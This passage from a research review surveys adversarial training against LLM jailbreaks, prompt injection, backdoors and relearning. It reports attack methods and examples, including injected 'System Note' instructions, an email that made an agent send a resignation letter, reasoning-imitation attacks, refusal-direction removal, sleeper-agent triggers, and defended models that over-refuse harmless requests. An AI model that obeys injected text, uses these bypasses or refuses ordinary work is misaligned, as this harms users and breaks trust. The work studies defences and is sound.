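$$R\;\le\;O\!\left(\frac{(1+M\rho^2/N^2)\,\sum_i\sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\varepsilon^4}\right)+O(1)$$

A larger ε makes the denominator larger and the bound smaller. Fu and Wang conclude that this explains why continuous adversarial training works.

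The simplest case of their solution shows what kind of protection the network gains. Suppose each list holds a single number with variance 1, there are many worked examples, and the embedding multiplies each number by s. After training, the network's prediction is approximately

$$\hat y\;\approx\;\frac{s^2}{s^2+\varepsilon^2}\times\text{correct answer}$$

With s = 1, training at ε = 1 halves every prediction, and training at ε = 3 divides it by ten. Any error an attacker can cause shrinks by the same factor. The network becomes robust by responding less to its examples, and at a very large ε it predicts roughly zero for any input. This resembles a chatbot that refuses everything, and is consistent with the MMLU score of zero in the Gemma experiments.

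The proof assumes a single layer of linear attention, a particular starting point for training and an embedding with no more dimensions than the input. It also replaces the true training loss with a simpler upper bound. The singular values are those of the trained network, so they may change with ε. The result gives only an upper bound on the error, so the actual error need not fall as ε grows.

The regression problem has no harmful or harmless requests, so the theory can't explain why a real language model refuses harmful requests without also refusing harmless ones. The theory also doesn't cover rewording, where CAT does worst.

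### Two refinements of the training loss

Fu and Wang used their bound to design ER-CAT. The bound is smallest when no singular value of the model's embedding matrix is very large or very small, so ER-CAT adds a penalty on how much these values vary. They tested it on six models and measured utility by how often a judge preferred a model's answers to those of an older model, adjusting for length.

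| Model | Preferred answers: original | CAT | ER-CAT | GCG success: CAT | ER-CAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 76.9% | 36.7% | 65.1% | 12.6% | 16.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 91.0% | 15.8% | 29.1% | 7.4% | 7.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | 86.7% | 67.5% | 65.8% | 23.6% | 15.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.0% | 45.7% | 29.7% | 3.4% | 2.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 91.1% | 77.1% | 74.1% | 20.6% | 16.8% |
| Gemma 2B | 64.0% | 41.8% | 40.4% | 18.0% | 16.0% |

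The harm CAT does to a model is much easier to see in these results than in multiple-choice scores. Mistral lost 3.6 points on MMLU in the 2024 experiments, but in these experiments the rate at which the judge preferred its answers fell from 91.0% to 15.8%. The two teams used different versions of Mistral and different training settings, so CAT may have done less harm in the earlier experiments.

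ER-CAT kept more utility than CAT on Vicuna and Mistral, about the same on most other models, and much less on Llama 3.1. The gains on Vicuna and Mistral may not come from the new penalty, because Fu and Wang also gave the adversarial part of the loss a weight of 0.5 in CAT but only 0.1 in ER-CAT, and a lower weight could preserve utility by itself. Varying the strength of the penalty from 0.2 to 1.0 made no consistent difference. Training CAT with a weight of 0.1 and no penalty would have separated the two effects.

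*Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) introduces WARDEN, which keeps the embedding attack unchanged but weights the training examples differently. CAT and MixAT average the adversarial loss over all examples, so a few serious failures can have little effect if the model resists most attacks. WARDEN weights each example in proportion to exp(L/τ), where L is the example's loss, so a smaller τ puts more emphasis on the hardest examples. For two examples with losses of 1 and 3, the harder one gets 55% of the weight at τ = 10 and 88% at τ = 1. WARDEN adjusts τ during training.

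WARDEN helped most where the original method had left the model vulnerable. On Mistral, it reduced CAPO's average attack success rate from 44.1% to 20.6% with little change in utility. But some models became robust by refusing more. Adding WARDEN to CAT cut the attack success rate on Llama-3-8B from 6.3% to zero, but the model answered 65% of simple harmless commands, down from 100%. On Zephyr, one version roughly halved CAPO's attack success rate, while the share of harmless commands answered fell from 97.5% to 47.5%.

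These averages cover plain harmful requests, human-written jailbreaks, AutoDAN and GCG, but not PAIR, against which CAT had done poorly. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that emphasising the hardest known examples doesn't guarantee protection against very different attacks.

### What newer attacks do to these defences

In 2024, Xhonneux and colleagues tested CAT and CAPO against an adaptive attack that combined a hand-tuned prompt with an automatic search. The attack always succeeded against the original Phi-3-Mini but never against the versions trained with CAT or CAPO.

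A newer attack, called Inpainting, is far more successful. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*. The attack starts from a harmful answer and uses a diffusion language model, which can fill in any missing part of a text, to write prompts that would naturally come before that answer. The attacker then tries these prompts on the target model.

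The Inpainting attack succeeded on 88% of 100 harmful requests against Llama-3-8B trained with CAT, and on 77% against the same model trained with MixAT with GCG. In the MixAT paper, seven kinds of attack had a combined success rate of only 15% against that base model after training with MixAT with GCG. The two papers used different requests and judges, but those differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

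Hu and colleagues argue that embedding attacks thoroughly search the area around each training prompt but miss most of the natural ways to phrase a request. Their method, DAT, generates varied prompts by inpainting and then applies embedding attacks to them. They set no limit on ε and restrict the adversary only by its number of steps. The table compares the parts of DAT on Llama-3-8B. "Random variations" is an attack that keeps making random changes to a request until one version works.

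| Training | Inpainting | Random variations | Any of five attacks | XSTest requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 99% | 100% | 66.0% |
| Embedding attacks (CAT) | 88% | 0% | 88% | 46.4% |
| Inpainted prompts only | 23% | 88% | 88% | 53.6% |
| Both (DAT) | 32% | 0% | 36% | 46.4% |

The original model's XSTest score is much lower here than in *MIXAT*, so scores are comparable only within each table. In both tables, training on embedding attacks or realistic text alone gave narrow protection, and combining them protected much better. The model trained with DAT also answered as many XSTest requests as the one trained with CAT. On the larger Qwen2.5-14B, at least one attack succeeded on 93% of requests after CAT, 75% after MixAT with GCG and 18% after DAT.

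The comparison favours DAT, because Inpainting was the strongest attack in the test and DAT had trained on prompts from the same process. Natural prompts from a different source might work better against DAT. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger adaptive attacks bypassed other defences trained on known attacks.

*Adversarial Self-Distillation*, from October 2026, found another weakness in DAT. Some systems let users write the first few words of the model's answer, so an attacker can make the model begin by complying. A Qwen model trained with DAT then often continued to comply or produced broken text. DAT, like CAT, uses a fixed refusal in training, which trains the model to begin a refusal but not to stop partway through a harmful answer.

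In the paper's alternative, the model writes its own answer to an attacked prompt. A frozen copy of the model is given the original request, sometimes with an instruction to refuse it, and predicts what should come next at each point in that answer. Training moves the attacked model towards those predictions, which trains it to abandon harmful answers it has already begun. On both models tested, attacks succeeded less often after this training than after DAT, but the models still refused some harmless requests.

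## Prompt injection: embedding attacks against strong text attacks

Unlike a jailbreak, where the user is the attacker, a prompt injection comes from a third party who hides instructions in something the model reads for a harmless user, such as an email or a web page. The danger has grown as developers turn language models into agents that can send messages, run programs and spend money. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) mention a real case in which an attacker gave a GitHub issue, a public report of a software problem, a specially written title. A coding agent read the title and ran the attacker's code.

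Chen and colleagues tried training against embedding attacks, then dropped them for an adversary that writes text.

### What the attacker controls

Before a message reaches the model, software wraps it in markers that show its role. In SecPO, the user's request has the role "user" and anything from an outside source has the role "input". Training teaches the model to use "input" text as information without following instructions in it. A well-written library keeps outside text in its assigned role, though an attacker can still type text that imitates the markers.

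The attacker can therefore supply only content, usually text, in a part of the prompt that the model should not obey. An attacker who sends an email, for example, cannot set the model's embeddings directly.

Chen and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the user's request, the surrounding data and the format of the markers, but has no access to the model's weights. They point out that this favours the attacker, who in practice may not know what the user will ask.

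### Six versions of embedding training

The starting point was Meta-SecAlign, a 2025 defence that trains on fixed text attacks. It takes a user's request with accompanying data and inserts an unrelated instruction at the beginning or end of the data. The model learns to prefer answering the user's request over answering the inserted instruction. Training uses direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard method for learning from pairs of better and worse answers.

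Fixed attacks are weak, but searching for stronger ones is slow. Chen and colleagues estimate that the fastest gradient-based text searches take about one GPU-minute per example, or roughly 320 GPU-hours for their 19,157 training examples. Embedding attacks were expected to make the search faster.

The adversary added ten extra embeddings to each inserted instruction, starting from those of common words such as "the" and "of". It adjusted them for five or ten steps to make the model more likely to obey the instruction, and DPO then updated the model. Unlike CAT's adversary, which only shifts existing tokens, this one adds new positions, as a person adding words would.

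The team tried three positions for the extra embeddings on Llama-3.1-8B. In the table, MMLU-Pro contains difficult multiple-choice questions and GSM8K contains school math problems. AlpacaEval2 measures how often a judge preferred the model's answers to those of a reference model.

| Training | Successful attacks (fixed test) | MMLU-Pro | GSM8K | AlpacaEval2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.1% | 46.5% | 82.9% | 23.7% |
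| Fixed text attacks | 1.8% | 46.7% | 84.4% | 24.0% |
| Embeddings at random places, 5 steps | 7.0% | 45.3% | 82.6% | 18.3% |
| Embeddings at random places, 10 steps | 4.4% | 40.4% | 79.8% | 17.2% |
| Embeddings between sentences, 5 steps | 3.3% | 45.2% | 83.0% | 18.4% |
| Embeddings between sentences, 10 steps | 2.2% | 25.9% | 69.7% | 16.9% |
| Embeddings at the end, 5 steps | 4.4% | 46.7% | 83.5% | 19.6% |
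| Embeddings at the end, 10 steps | 2.2% | 38.9% | 80.4% | 17.0% |

All six versions let through more attacks than the model trained on fixed text. A longer search improved security every time but made the model less capable. The loss was largest between sentences, where going from five search steps to ten cut the MMLU-Pro score from 45.2% to 25.9%. The model trained on fixed text scored 46.7%.

Chen and colleagues said they dropped the method because none of its six versions beat training on fixed text, and because real attackers supply text rather than arbitrary embeddings.

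### A test that strong text attacks would also have failed

The loss of capability is good evidence against the ten-step versions. The security result is much weaker evidence because the test used only six fixed attack templates. Those attacks succeeded only 1.8% of the time against the model trained on fixed text, which left almost no room for improvement. But an adaptive attacker with 800 attempts at each example succeeded against the same model 89.1% of the time.

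Another result in the paper shows how misleading the fixed test can be. After Chen and colleagues trained Llama with DPO on strong text attacks, the fixed attacks succeeded 2.3% of the time, slightly more often than after training on fixed text. By that measure, training on strong text attacks was no better than training on the best embedding attacks. But it reduced the adaptive attacker's success rate from 89.1% to 29.2%. The paper reports no adaptive attacks on the embedding-trained models, so nobody knows whether their training also made them more resistant to such attacks.

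The five-step version with embeddings at the end would have been the best candidate for an adaptive test. It kept its MMLU-Pro score, and its AlpacaEval2 score of 19.6% was close to the 19.4% that Llama scored after DPO training on strong text attacks. The drop on AlpacaEval2 may therefore come from combining DPO with a stronger adversary rather than from embeddings in particular.

The experiment also covers only one small model and one loss function. Chen and colleagues didn't try embedding attacks with their improved loss or combine them with strong text attacks. In the jailbreak experiments, combining embedding attacks with varied text worked best.

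There is still some reason to expect poor transfer. CAT protected well against GCG's gibberish jailbreaks but often poorly against PAIR's rewrites. Chen and colleagues exclude gibberish from their main threat model because a simple filter can catch it, and most of the adaptive attacks they care about work by rewriting, as PAIR does.

### A strong adversary that writes text

They instead chose a version of PAIR as the adversary. For each training example, one language model writes eight candidate injections in each round, and the model in training responds to each. A judge model scores the responses from 1 to 10 for how closely they follow the injected instruction, and suggests improvements to the injections. After 30 rounds, or 240 attempts, the highest-scoring injection goes into the training set.

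In one example, the user asks for a program to find prime numbers in a given range. The winning injection repeats the request, then adds a "System Note" that a final validation step requires an anagram of "fire".

This adversary has more information than most real attackers. It is given the user's exact request and the model's response to every attempt, whereas someone who plants text on a web page usually has to guess what visitors will ask their agents. Its number of attempts is less extreme, since a determined attacker could practise more than 240 times on their own copy of an agent. A real attacker could also put any of its injections in a document.

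Chen and colleagues also changed the loss. Let x be the prompt with the injection, y₊ the answer to the user's request and y₋ the answer to the injected instruction. Let π be the model in training and π₀ the original model. Both losses have the form

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_+\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_+\mid x')}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_-\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_-\mid x')}\right)$$

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is 0.1. In DPO, x′ is the prompt with the injection. In SecPO, x′ is the same prompt without it.

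DPO therefore compares the model being trained with the original model after the injection has misled it. SecPO instead compares the model being trained with how the original behaves when there is no attack, which is how an ideal defended model would behave.

A made-up example shows the effect. Define a model's lead as the log-probability of the right answer minus that of the hijacked one. Suppose the original model's lead is −50 with the injection and +100 without it, and that training has raised the new model's lead to +10 with the injection present. The expression in brackets is then

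$$\text{DPO: } 0.1\,(10+50)=6 \qquad\qquad \text{SecPO: } 0.1\,(10-100)=-9$$

The size of the next update is proportional to σ of minus this number, a factor of about 0.0025 for DPO and nearly 1 for SecPO. DPO will therefore change the model very little more on this example. But this injection cut the original model's lead by 150 points, so a better-worded one might easily overcome a lead of 10. SecPO keeps increasing the lead until it is near 100.

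### Results on agents

The whole training run on Llama took 18 hours on 16 GPUs. The team then reused the saved injections to train a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, without searching for new ones. They tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents use tools for tasks such as handling email and booking travel. The adaptive attack was a genetic search that evolved injections over up to 800 attempts.

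AgentDyn tests agents on ordinary tasks where they have to change their plans based on what they read. DTaP contains 1,998 fixed but difficult attacks, and the team used 1,838 of them.

| Measure on Qwen3.6-27B | No defence | Meta-SecAlign | SecPO with strong attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo: adaptive attack success | 81.3% | 78.8% | 8.8% |
| AgentDojo: ordinary tasks completed | 89.7% | 87.6% | 90.7% |
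| AgentDyn: ordinary tasks completed | 71.7% | 76.7% | 71.7% |
| DTaP: attack success | 50.8% | 45.9% | 7.6% |
| DTaP: tasks completed under attack | 65.8% | 70.0% | 74.5% |

The 8.8% is 7 successes in 80 cases (95% confidence interval 3.6% to 17.2%), so the improvement over Meta-SecAlign is far too large to be chance. Chen and colleagues found no noticeable loss of utility. The five-point difference on AgentDyn is only three tasks out of 60.

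The protection also extended well beyond the training attacks. No training example involved an agent using tools or contained images, yet an adaptive attack that writes instructions on pictures never succeeded against the SecPO model, even with 1,600 attempts. The same attack succeeded 77% to 100% of the time against Meta-SecAlign, depending on the attacker's goal.

The attacks that still worked often presented the attacker's instruction as a necessary step in the user's task. In one case, the attacker claimed in a project's README file that the project's tests would pass only if the agent wrote and ran an extra program using MD5, a weak hash function. The agent did so and also completed the user's task.

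### How much came from the attacks and how much from the loss

Meta-SecAlign differs from the final method in both its attacks and its loss, so the fall from 78.8% to 8.8% doesn't show which change mattered. The team separated the effects of the two changes on SEP, a benchmark of simpler tasks where the model follows an instruction about some data. They used the genetic search and two other attacks that the training had not included: TAP, which explores a branching tree of rewrites, and PISmith, which trains an attacker model by reinforcement learning, rewarding successful injections.

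| Model | Attack | Fixed attacks, DPO | Strong attacks, DPO | Strong attacks, SecPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Genetic | 89.1% | 29.2% | 12.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | TAP | 84.6% | 31.9% | 12.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PISmith | 95.1% | 23.5% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Genetic | 93.7% | 60.9% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | TAP | 90.1% | 46.5% | 12.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | PISmith | 94.0% | 6.5% | 1.8% |

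Training Llama on stronger attacks lowered attack success rates by 53 to 72 percentage points, and the new loss lowered them by another 17 to 20. On Qwen, the new loss lowered the genetic search's success rate more than the stronger training attacks did. Those attacks had been designed to work on Llama, which may be why they helped Qwen less.

How much the loss contributes may depend on the order of the steps. Chen and colleagues don't report results for these three attacks on a model trained with the new loss and fixed attacks, so the table can't show what the loss would achieve by itself. They also don't break down the adaptive AgentDojo result in this way.

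To isolate the effect of the training attacks more cleanly, the team also took a different defence, SecOPD, and changed only the injections in its training set, replacing them with their optimised ones. On Qwen, the success rate of the genetic search on SEP fell from 86.7% to 34.4%, and that of the DTaP attacks from 48.4% to 15.5%. The share of ordinary AgentDojo tasks completed fell from 93.8% to 92.8%. Training against strong text attacks evidently helps even without the SecPO loss.

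### Attackers that can read the agent's reasoning

Companies that deploy agents can give a training adversary knowledge that no outsider has. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company does this for the agent in its Atlas browser. An attacker model sends an injection to a simulator, which returns a full record of how the agent would act and its reasoning, which OpenAI doesn't disclose to users. The attacker can then revise the injection and try again.

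One attack it found was an email telling the agent to send the user's chief executive a resignation letter. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and resigned on the user's behalf. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent on attacks like this and released it to all Atlas users, but published no figures for attack success or utility.

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) gives more detail about a later attacker from the company, also called GPT-Red. The attacker can change only what a realistic attacker might, usually one tool response or a few unprotected files, and attacks that break these rules earn no reward. However, it sometimes sees the full record of the agent's behaviour, often with the probability the agent gave each token.

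GPT-Red, the attacker, learned by self-play against several defending models that trained at the same time. The defenders earned rewards for completing the user's task as well as for resisting the attack, so refusing everything was a poor strategy. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6.

The attacker was strong. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *GPT‑Red* (2026), reports that the attacker broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of cases on scenarios from a public competition, compared with 13% for human attackers. The attacker also found an attack on a simulated vending-machine agent that then worked on the real machine.

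The attacker learned to write text that imitates the agent's own reasoning, so that the agent mistakes the attacker's plan for its own. An attacker that can read the real reasoning has an obvious advantage in writing it. Yet Wallace and colleagues note that another research group found the same kind of attack at about the same time, presumably without OpenAI's privileged access. In this case, at least, the unrealistic adversary found a weakness that outsiders could also find.

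GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9% of these imitation attacks, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1. GPT-Red's success rate on the competition scenarios fell below 4%. OpenAI also kept the stronger half of GPT-Red's attacks and some whole types of task out of training. Across these tests, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over half and 89% of the attacks. OpenAI reports that ordinary capabilities were unaffected but doesn't give the scores.

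GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6 differ in much more than training against GPT-Red, so comparing them can't show how much that training contributed. In a better-controlled experiment on a smaller model, Wallace and colleagues found that training against a self-play attacker gave more robustness than training against attackers that didn't learn. But they didn't test whether it helps to let the attacker see the agent's reasoning. They could test this by training two copies of a model, one against an attacker that sees the reasoning and one against an attacker that sees only the actions.

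Google's red team uses attacks that rely on different amounts of information about the target. *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes one attack, Actor Critic, that uses the target's probability scores, and another that uses only the text the target generates. Google uses the results to protect its systems and track their security. But Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that prompt injection is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on" from.

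Chen and colleagues' 800-attempt AgentDojo attack succeeded in 11.3% of cases against GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had trained against predecessors of GPT-Red, and in 90.0% against Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both models completed more than 93% of the ordinary tasks. One deployed agent can therefore resist a strong adaptive attack much better than another without being noticeably worse at its ordinary work. The gap doesn't measure how much adversarial training helped, because the models differ in many other ways and the team ran Gemini at a lower reasoning setting.

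## Perturbed hidden activations against jailbreaks, backdoors and relearning

A language model with 32 layers updates each token's word embedding 32 times before it predicts the next token. The resulting vectors are called hidden, or latent, activations. An adversary that edits them might expose backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger.

### The Surgeon and its limits

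Adam Jermyn proposed such an adversary, called the Surgeon, in the 2022 post *Latent Adversarial Training*. The model processes an input as usual. The Surgeon then looks for an edit to the activations, such as adding 5 to one neuron, that makes the model do badly. The developer trains the model to behave well despite the edit.

The earlier model that misbehaves if it sees the factors of RSA-2048 presumably has an internal representation of whether it has seen them. The Surgeon can trigger the misbehavior by changing that representation, without needing the factors or even a pseudo-input describing them. Jermyn compares such edits to intrusive thoughts, which a safe model should be able to have without acting on them.

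Without limits, the Surgeon's job is too easy. If the developer wants a model never to write the word "kill", the Surgeon can push the final layer's activations towards that word, and no amount of training will help. Jermyn would therefore keep the Surgeon out of the last few layers and rely on interpretability tools to check them. The Surgeon should also edit only a small share of a layer's activations, perhaps 10%, because editing all of them could replace the model's entire state. Each edit should be limited in size, since one extreme value can break the output in ways unrelated to safety.

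If the Surgeon always wins, this suggests that the limits are too loose. The model does badly no matter what it has learned, so training makes no progress. Jermyn suggests finding suitable limits on small models, or starting with tight limits and relaxing them as the model improves.

A commenter on the post pointed out a problem with limiting the size of each edit. Suppose the RSA switch flips only if its activation rises by 50, and the Surgeon may add at most 5 to any neuron. The Surgeon would have to find small edits to many earlier neurons that together flip the switch, which might be as hard as factoring the number. The commenter proposed limiting the total size of all edits instead. With a limit of 50, the Surgeon could add all 50 to the switch or add 5 to each of ten neurons.

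Later researchers mostly limited the total size of the edits and dropped the limit on their number, so their adversaries usually change every activation slightly. In a typical setup, from *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026), the adversary takes 16 search steps and can change the embeddings and layers 8, 16 and 24, with an ℓ2 budget of 6.

### Hiding a bad circuit instead of removing it

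Another commenter asked whether this training might push a model to "encrypt" its internal workings. The training loss is low whether the model has lost the bad switch or still has one too tangled for the Surgeon to find.

One reply was that a model could do this deliberately only if it knew and could control its own activations, which would be difficult. But training penalises only the switches that the Surgeon finds, so it favours any change that makes a switch harder to find, even if the model doesn't intend it.

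Jermyn agreed that this pressure exists and that a weak Surgeon could produce hidden circuits instead of safe ones. But Jermyn hoped that models would become robust more easily than they would become encrypted. A developer can also make the Surgeon stronger, but then has to make sure that a good model can still beat it.

Jermyn also thought the method had to be used early, because it could no longer make a model safe once the model had become robustly deceptive. Jermyn guessed that early deception would involve a simple circuit that detects training and a switch connected to it, both fairly easy targets.

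### Training without examples of the failure

In 2024, Casper and colleagues tested latent adversarial training (LAT) as a defence against unforeseen failures. They gave each model several backdoors, then trained it on clean data with one of three kinds of change. These were adversarial changes to the input (pixels for images, embeddings for text), adversarial changes to a hidden layer, or random changes to that layer with the same norm as the adversarial ones. The random changes were a control to show whether the search for harmful changes mattered or any noise would work as well.

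The team varied the budget and the length of training, then looked for the best combinations of ordinary performance and robustness. On ImageNet, all the best combinations came from latent attacks. Latent attacks produced a 68% larger improvement than pixel attacks in the trade-off between accuracy and robustness to 18 kinds of attack not used in training. The advantage was also 68% for backdoors triggered by a pasted patch, but only 1.5% for those triggered by a natural feature of the picture. Most of the networks trained on pixel attacks became more vulnerable to the 18 other attacks.

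In this network, the adversary edited activations after all the convolutional blocks, just before the final averaging and classification, which Jermyn's first rule would have forbidden.

The advantage was much smaller on text. On Redwood Research's injury-detection task, latent attacks improved the trade-offs by only about 1% more than embedding attacks did, for both human-written attacks and backdoors. Latent attacks did best where ordinary performance and robustness were most evenly balanced, but embedding attacks and random changes sometimes did better elsewhere.

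For text generation, Casper and colleagues trained Llama 2 on a mixture of good text, bad text and eight backdoors, then fine-tuned it on good text alone. They did this with two datasets, using the same backdoors in both. Training against latent attacks removed the backdoors better than training against embedding attacks on one dataset, but worse on the other, BeaverTails. Training against latent attacks was still better at making the model forget the harmful text in BeaverTails.

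All three methods strengthened the backdoors with some settings and training lengths. Even random noise could do this, so the adversary's search can't be the only cause.

The comparison also gave latent attacks an advantage, because Casper and colleagues tried several hidden layers and kept the one that worked best, whereas there is only one input to attack. They acknowledge that LAT is less predictable and harder to configure than ordinary adversarial training.

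### Aiming at a known kind of harm

An adversary that just makes the model do badly may waste its budget on harmless errors. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, gave it a specific target. Let y be a safe answer to a harmful request and ŷ a harmful one, and let p_δ be the probability of an answer when the adversary has added δ to the activations. The adversary solves

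$$\min_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon}\; -\log p_\delta(\hat y)\;-\;\log\big(1-p_\delta(y)\big)$$

and the developer then trains the model's parameters θ with the two answers swapped:

$$\min_{\theta}\; -\log p_\delta(y)\;-\;\log\big(1-p_\delta(\hat y)\big)\;+\;L_{\text{ordinary}}$$

The last term is a utility loss, calculated without the attack. In the jailbreak experiments, the adversary could perturb hidden activations only at the prompt's token positions in layers 8, 16, 24 and 30, with a separate budget for each layer.

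The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B. Refusal training uses the same kind of loss but no attacks. A prefilling attack writes the beginning of the model's answer, and a many-shot attack fills the prompt with examples of compliance.

| Measure | Original | Refusal training | With embedding and latent attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR success | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling success | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
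| GCG success | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many-shot success (with GCG) | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0% |
| MMLU | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |
| Simple harmless requests answered | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |

Refusal training alone achieved most of the improvement against three of these four attacks. It failed against PAIR's rewrites, where adding perturbations to the hidden activations during training made the clearest difference. Adding them lowered the MMLU score by 2.5 points, while refusal training alone did not lower it. Training with the perturbations also took nine times as much computation.

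The last column combines embedding and latent attacks. Because the Llama 3 experiment had no version with embedding attacks alone, it can't show how much the latent attacks contributed. On Llama 2, where Sheshadri and colleagues trained an embedding-only version, adding latent attacks gave the best average robustness. The share of harmless requests answered rose from 94.4% to 96.2%, which is within the margin of error. The combined method used over 700 times fewer passes through the network than R2D2.

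Giving the adversary a target helped. An untargeted version protected Llama 3 about as well as the targeted one against some attacks, but much less well against others. The targeted version still had simple weaknesses. The team got past its defences by asking, supposedly for a school history class, how people made Molotov cocktails.

### Backdoors with an unknown trigger

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained a model with a backdoor that made it behave harmfully when a prompt indicated that the year was 2024. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, ordinary adversarial training often failed to remove the backdoor and could even strengthen it.

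A likely explanation is that an adversary working with text rarely finds the trigger. The developer then trains the model only on prompts without it. A model can do well on those prompts by learning to recognise the trigger more precisely, which makes its harmful behaviour harder to find.

Latent attacks might avoid this problem because they can produce the harmful behaviour without the trigger. Sheshadri and colleagues tested this on five models that another team had backdoored to answer harmful requests when the prompt contained a secret keyword. The developers in this experiment knew roughly what the harmful behaviour was but didn't know the keyword.

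They trained each model to prefer harmless answers using DPO, with and without latent attacks. A separate model then scored the safety of its answers to prompts containing the real keyword, with higher scores for safer answers. These are the scores for four of the models:

| Keyword | Before training | DPO | DPO with latent attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A string of digits and symbols | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 |
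| SpyL4bb | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 |

On the fifth model, DPO alone strengthened the backdoor. Even when the team trained with an approximate guess at the keyword, that model scored −12.7 with DPO alone and 2.4 with latent attacks added. The attacks reduced MMLU scores by less than one point, and the team found no substantial harm to answers to prompts without the keyword.

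This is better evidence for training against an impossible adversary than the jailbreak results are, because the same training without latent attacks mostly failed. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that LAT solves the sleeper-agent problem, but their experiment doesn't establish that, since they didn't test the sleeper-agent models and all of their own models had fewer than 10 billion parameters.

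They also knew what kind of behaviour to target. In Casper and colleagues' text-generation experiment, the backdoors produced nonsense strings, which a developer would have no reason to target, and training against untargeted latent attacks sometimes made the backdoors stronger. A developer who suspects a backdoor but can't guess what it does is closer to the situation in that experiment.

### Relearning

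Unlearning methods try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. One way to check them is to retrain the model on a small part of the removed material and see whether the rest returns. *Erase or Hide* (2025) ran this test on five common methods. Before retraining, the models answered none of the test questions on the forgotten material correctly. After retraining on 10% or 30% of that material, they recovered much of the rest, so the methods had evidently hidden the knowledge instead of erasing it.

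Sheshadri and colleagues added latent attacks to two methods for unlearning biology and cybersecurity knowledge, gradient ascent and RMU. Gradient ascent makes the model worse at predicting the unwanted text, and RMU scrambles the model's activations when it reads that text. The adversary edits the activations to bring the knowledge back, and the developer trains the model to forget it despite those edits.

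The team then retrained the models repeatedly on two examples. On average across all the tests, this restored 74.7% of the lost performance in models unlearned without latent attacks and 59.9% in those unlearned with them. Two of the comparisons show that these percentages overstate the protection. The original model scored 62.5% on the biology questions and 43.2% on cybersecurity, and guessing would give 25%.

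| Method and subject | After unlearning | After relearning | Points regained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, biology | 37.4% | 63.0% | 25.6 |
| With latent attacks | 26.9% | 55.4% | 28.5 |
| RMU, cybersecurity | 28.4% | 35.0% | 6.6 |
| With latent attacks | 24.4% | 31.0% | 6.6 |

In both comparisons, the models trained with latent attacks regained at least as many points as those trained without them. Their final scores were lower because they had started lower. Training with latent attacks made the initial unlearning more thorough but didn't slow the recovery.

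This leaves open whether LAT removes bad circuits or hides them. Sheshadri and colleagues hypothesise that it removes them, and write that their results support this but don't confirm it. A more direct test would examine the activations. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), an attacker who has the original model trains the unlearned model to reproduce the original's activations. Unlearning by gradient ascent failed almost completely against this attack, so it had probably left the internal knowledge intact. A method that changed the less prominent parts of the activations held up much better. The comparison did not include LAT. Both relearning attacks require access to the model's weights, and the next section covers tamper resistance against people who have that access.

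### Removing the refusal direction

Most latent adversaries search for a new edit to each example. Yu, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, replaced the search with a single calculation. Earlier work had found that a chatbot's tendency to refuse depends largely on one direction in its activations. To find this direction, they subtract the average activation on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones:

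$$r=\operatorname{mean}_{\text{harmful}}(h)-\operatorname{mean}_{\text{harmless}}(h)$$

If r̂ is the refusal direction r scaled to length 1, replacing an activation h with h − r̂(r̂ᵀh) removes the part of h along that direction. The model then often treats a harmful request as harmless.

Successful typed jailbreaks appear to do much the same thing. Yu and colleagues found that four kinds of jailbreak moved the activations away from refusal, and that these shifts aligned with the refusal direction much more closely than a random direction would. When they restored the usual value along that direction, the jailbreaks mostly stopped working. This is a more specific reason to expect training against latent attacks to transfer to typed ones than the general argument for latent attacks provides.

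The ReFAT method removes the refusal direction on about half of the harmful training requests and trains the model to refuse anyway. It recalculates the direction every four steps as the model changes. Each update takes the equivalent of 2.5 passes through the network, compared with 22 for methods that search for each edit.

Yu and colleagues also argue that removing the refusal direction is close to the worst edit an adversary could make. Their evidence is weak, because they compared this direction with only 99 random directions for each request. Activations have thousands of dimensions, and a random direction will seldom affect refusal much. A gradient search might have found a considerably worse edit.

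These are their attack success rates on Llama-3-8B:

| Training | GCG | PAIR | Refusal direction removed | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.1% | 29.9% | 53.3% | 65.9% |
| Refusal training | 28.3% | 29.1% | 50.8% | 65.0% |
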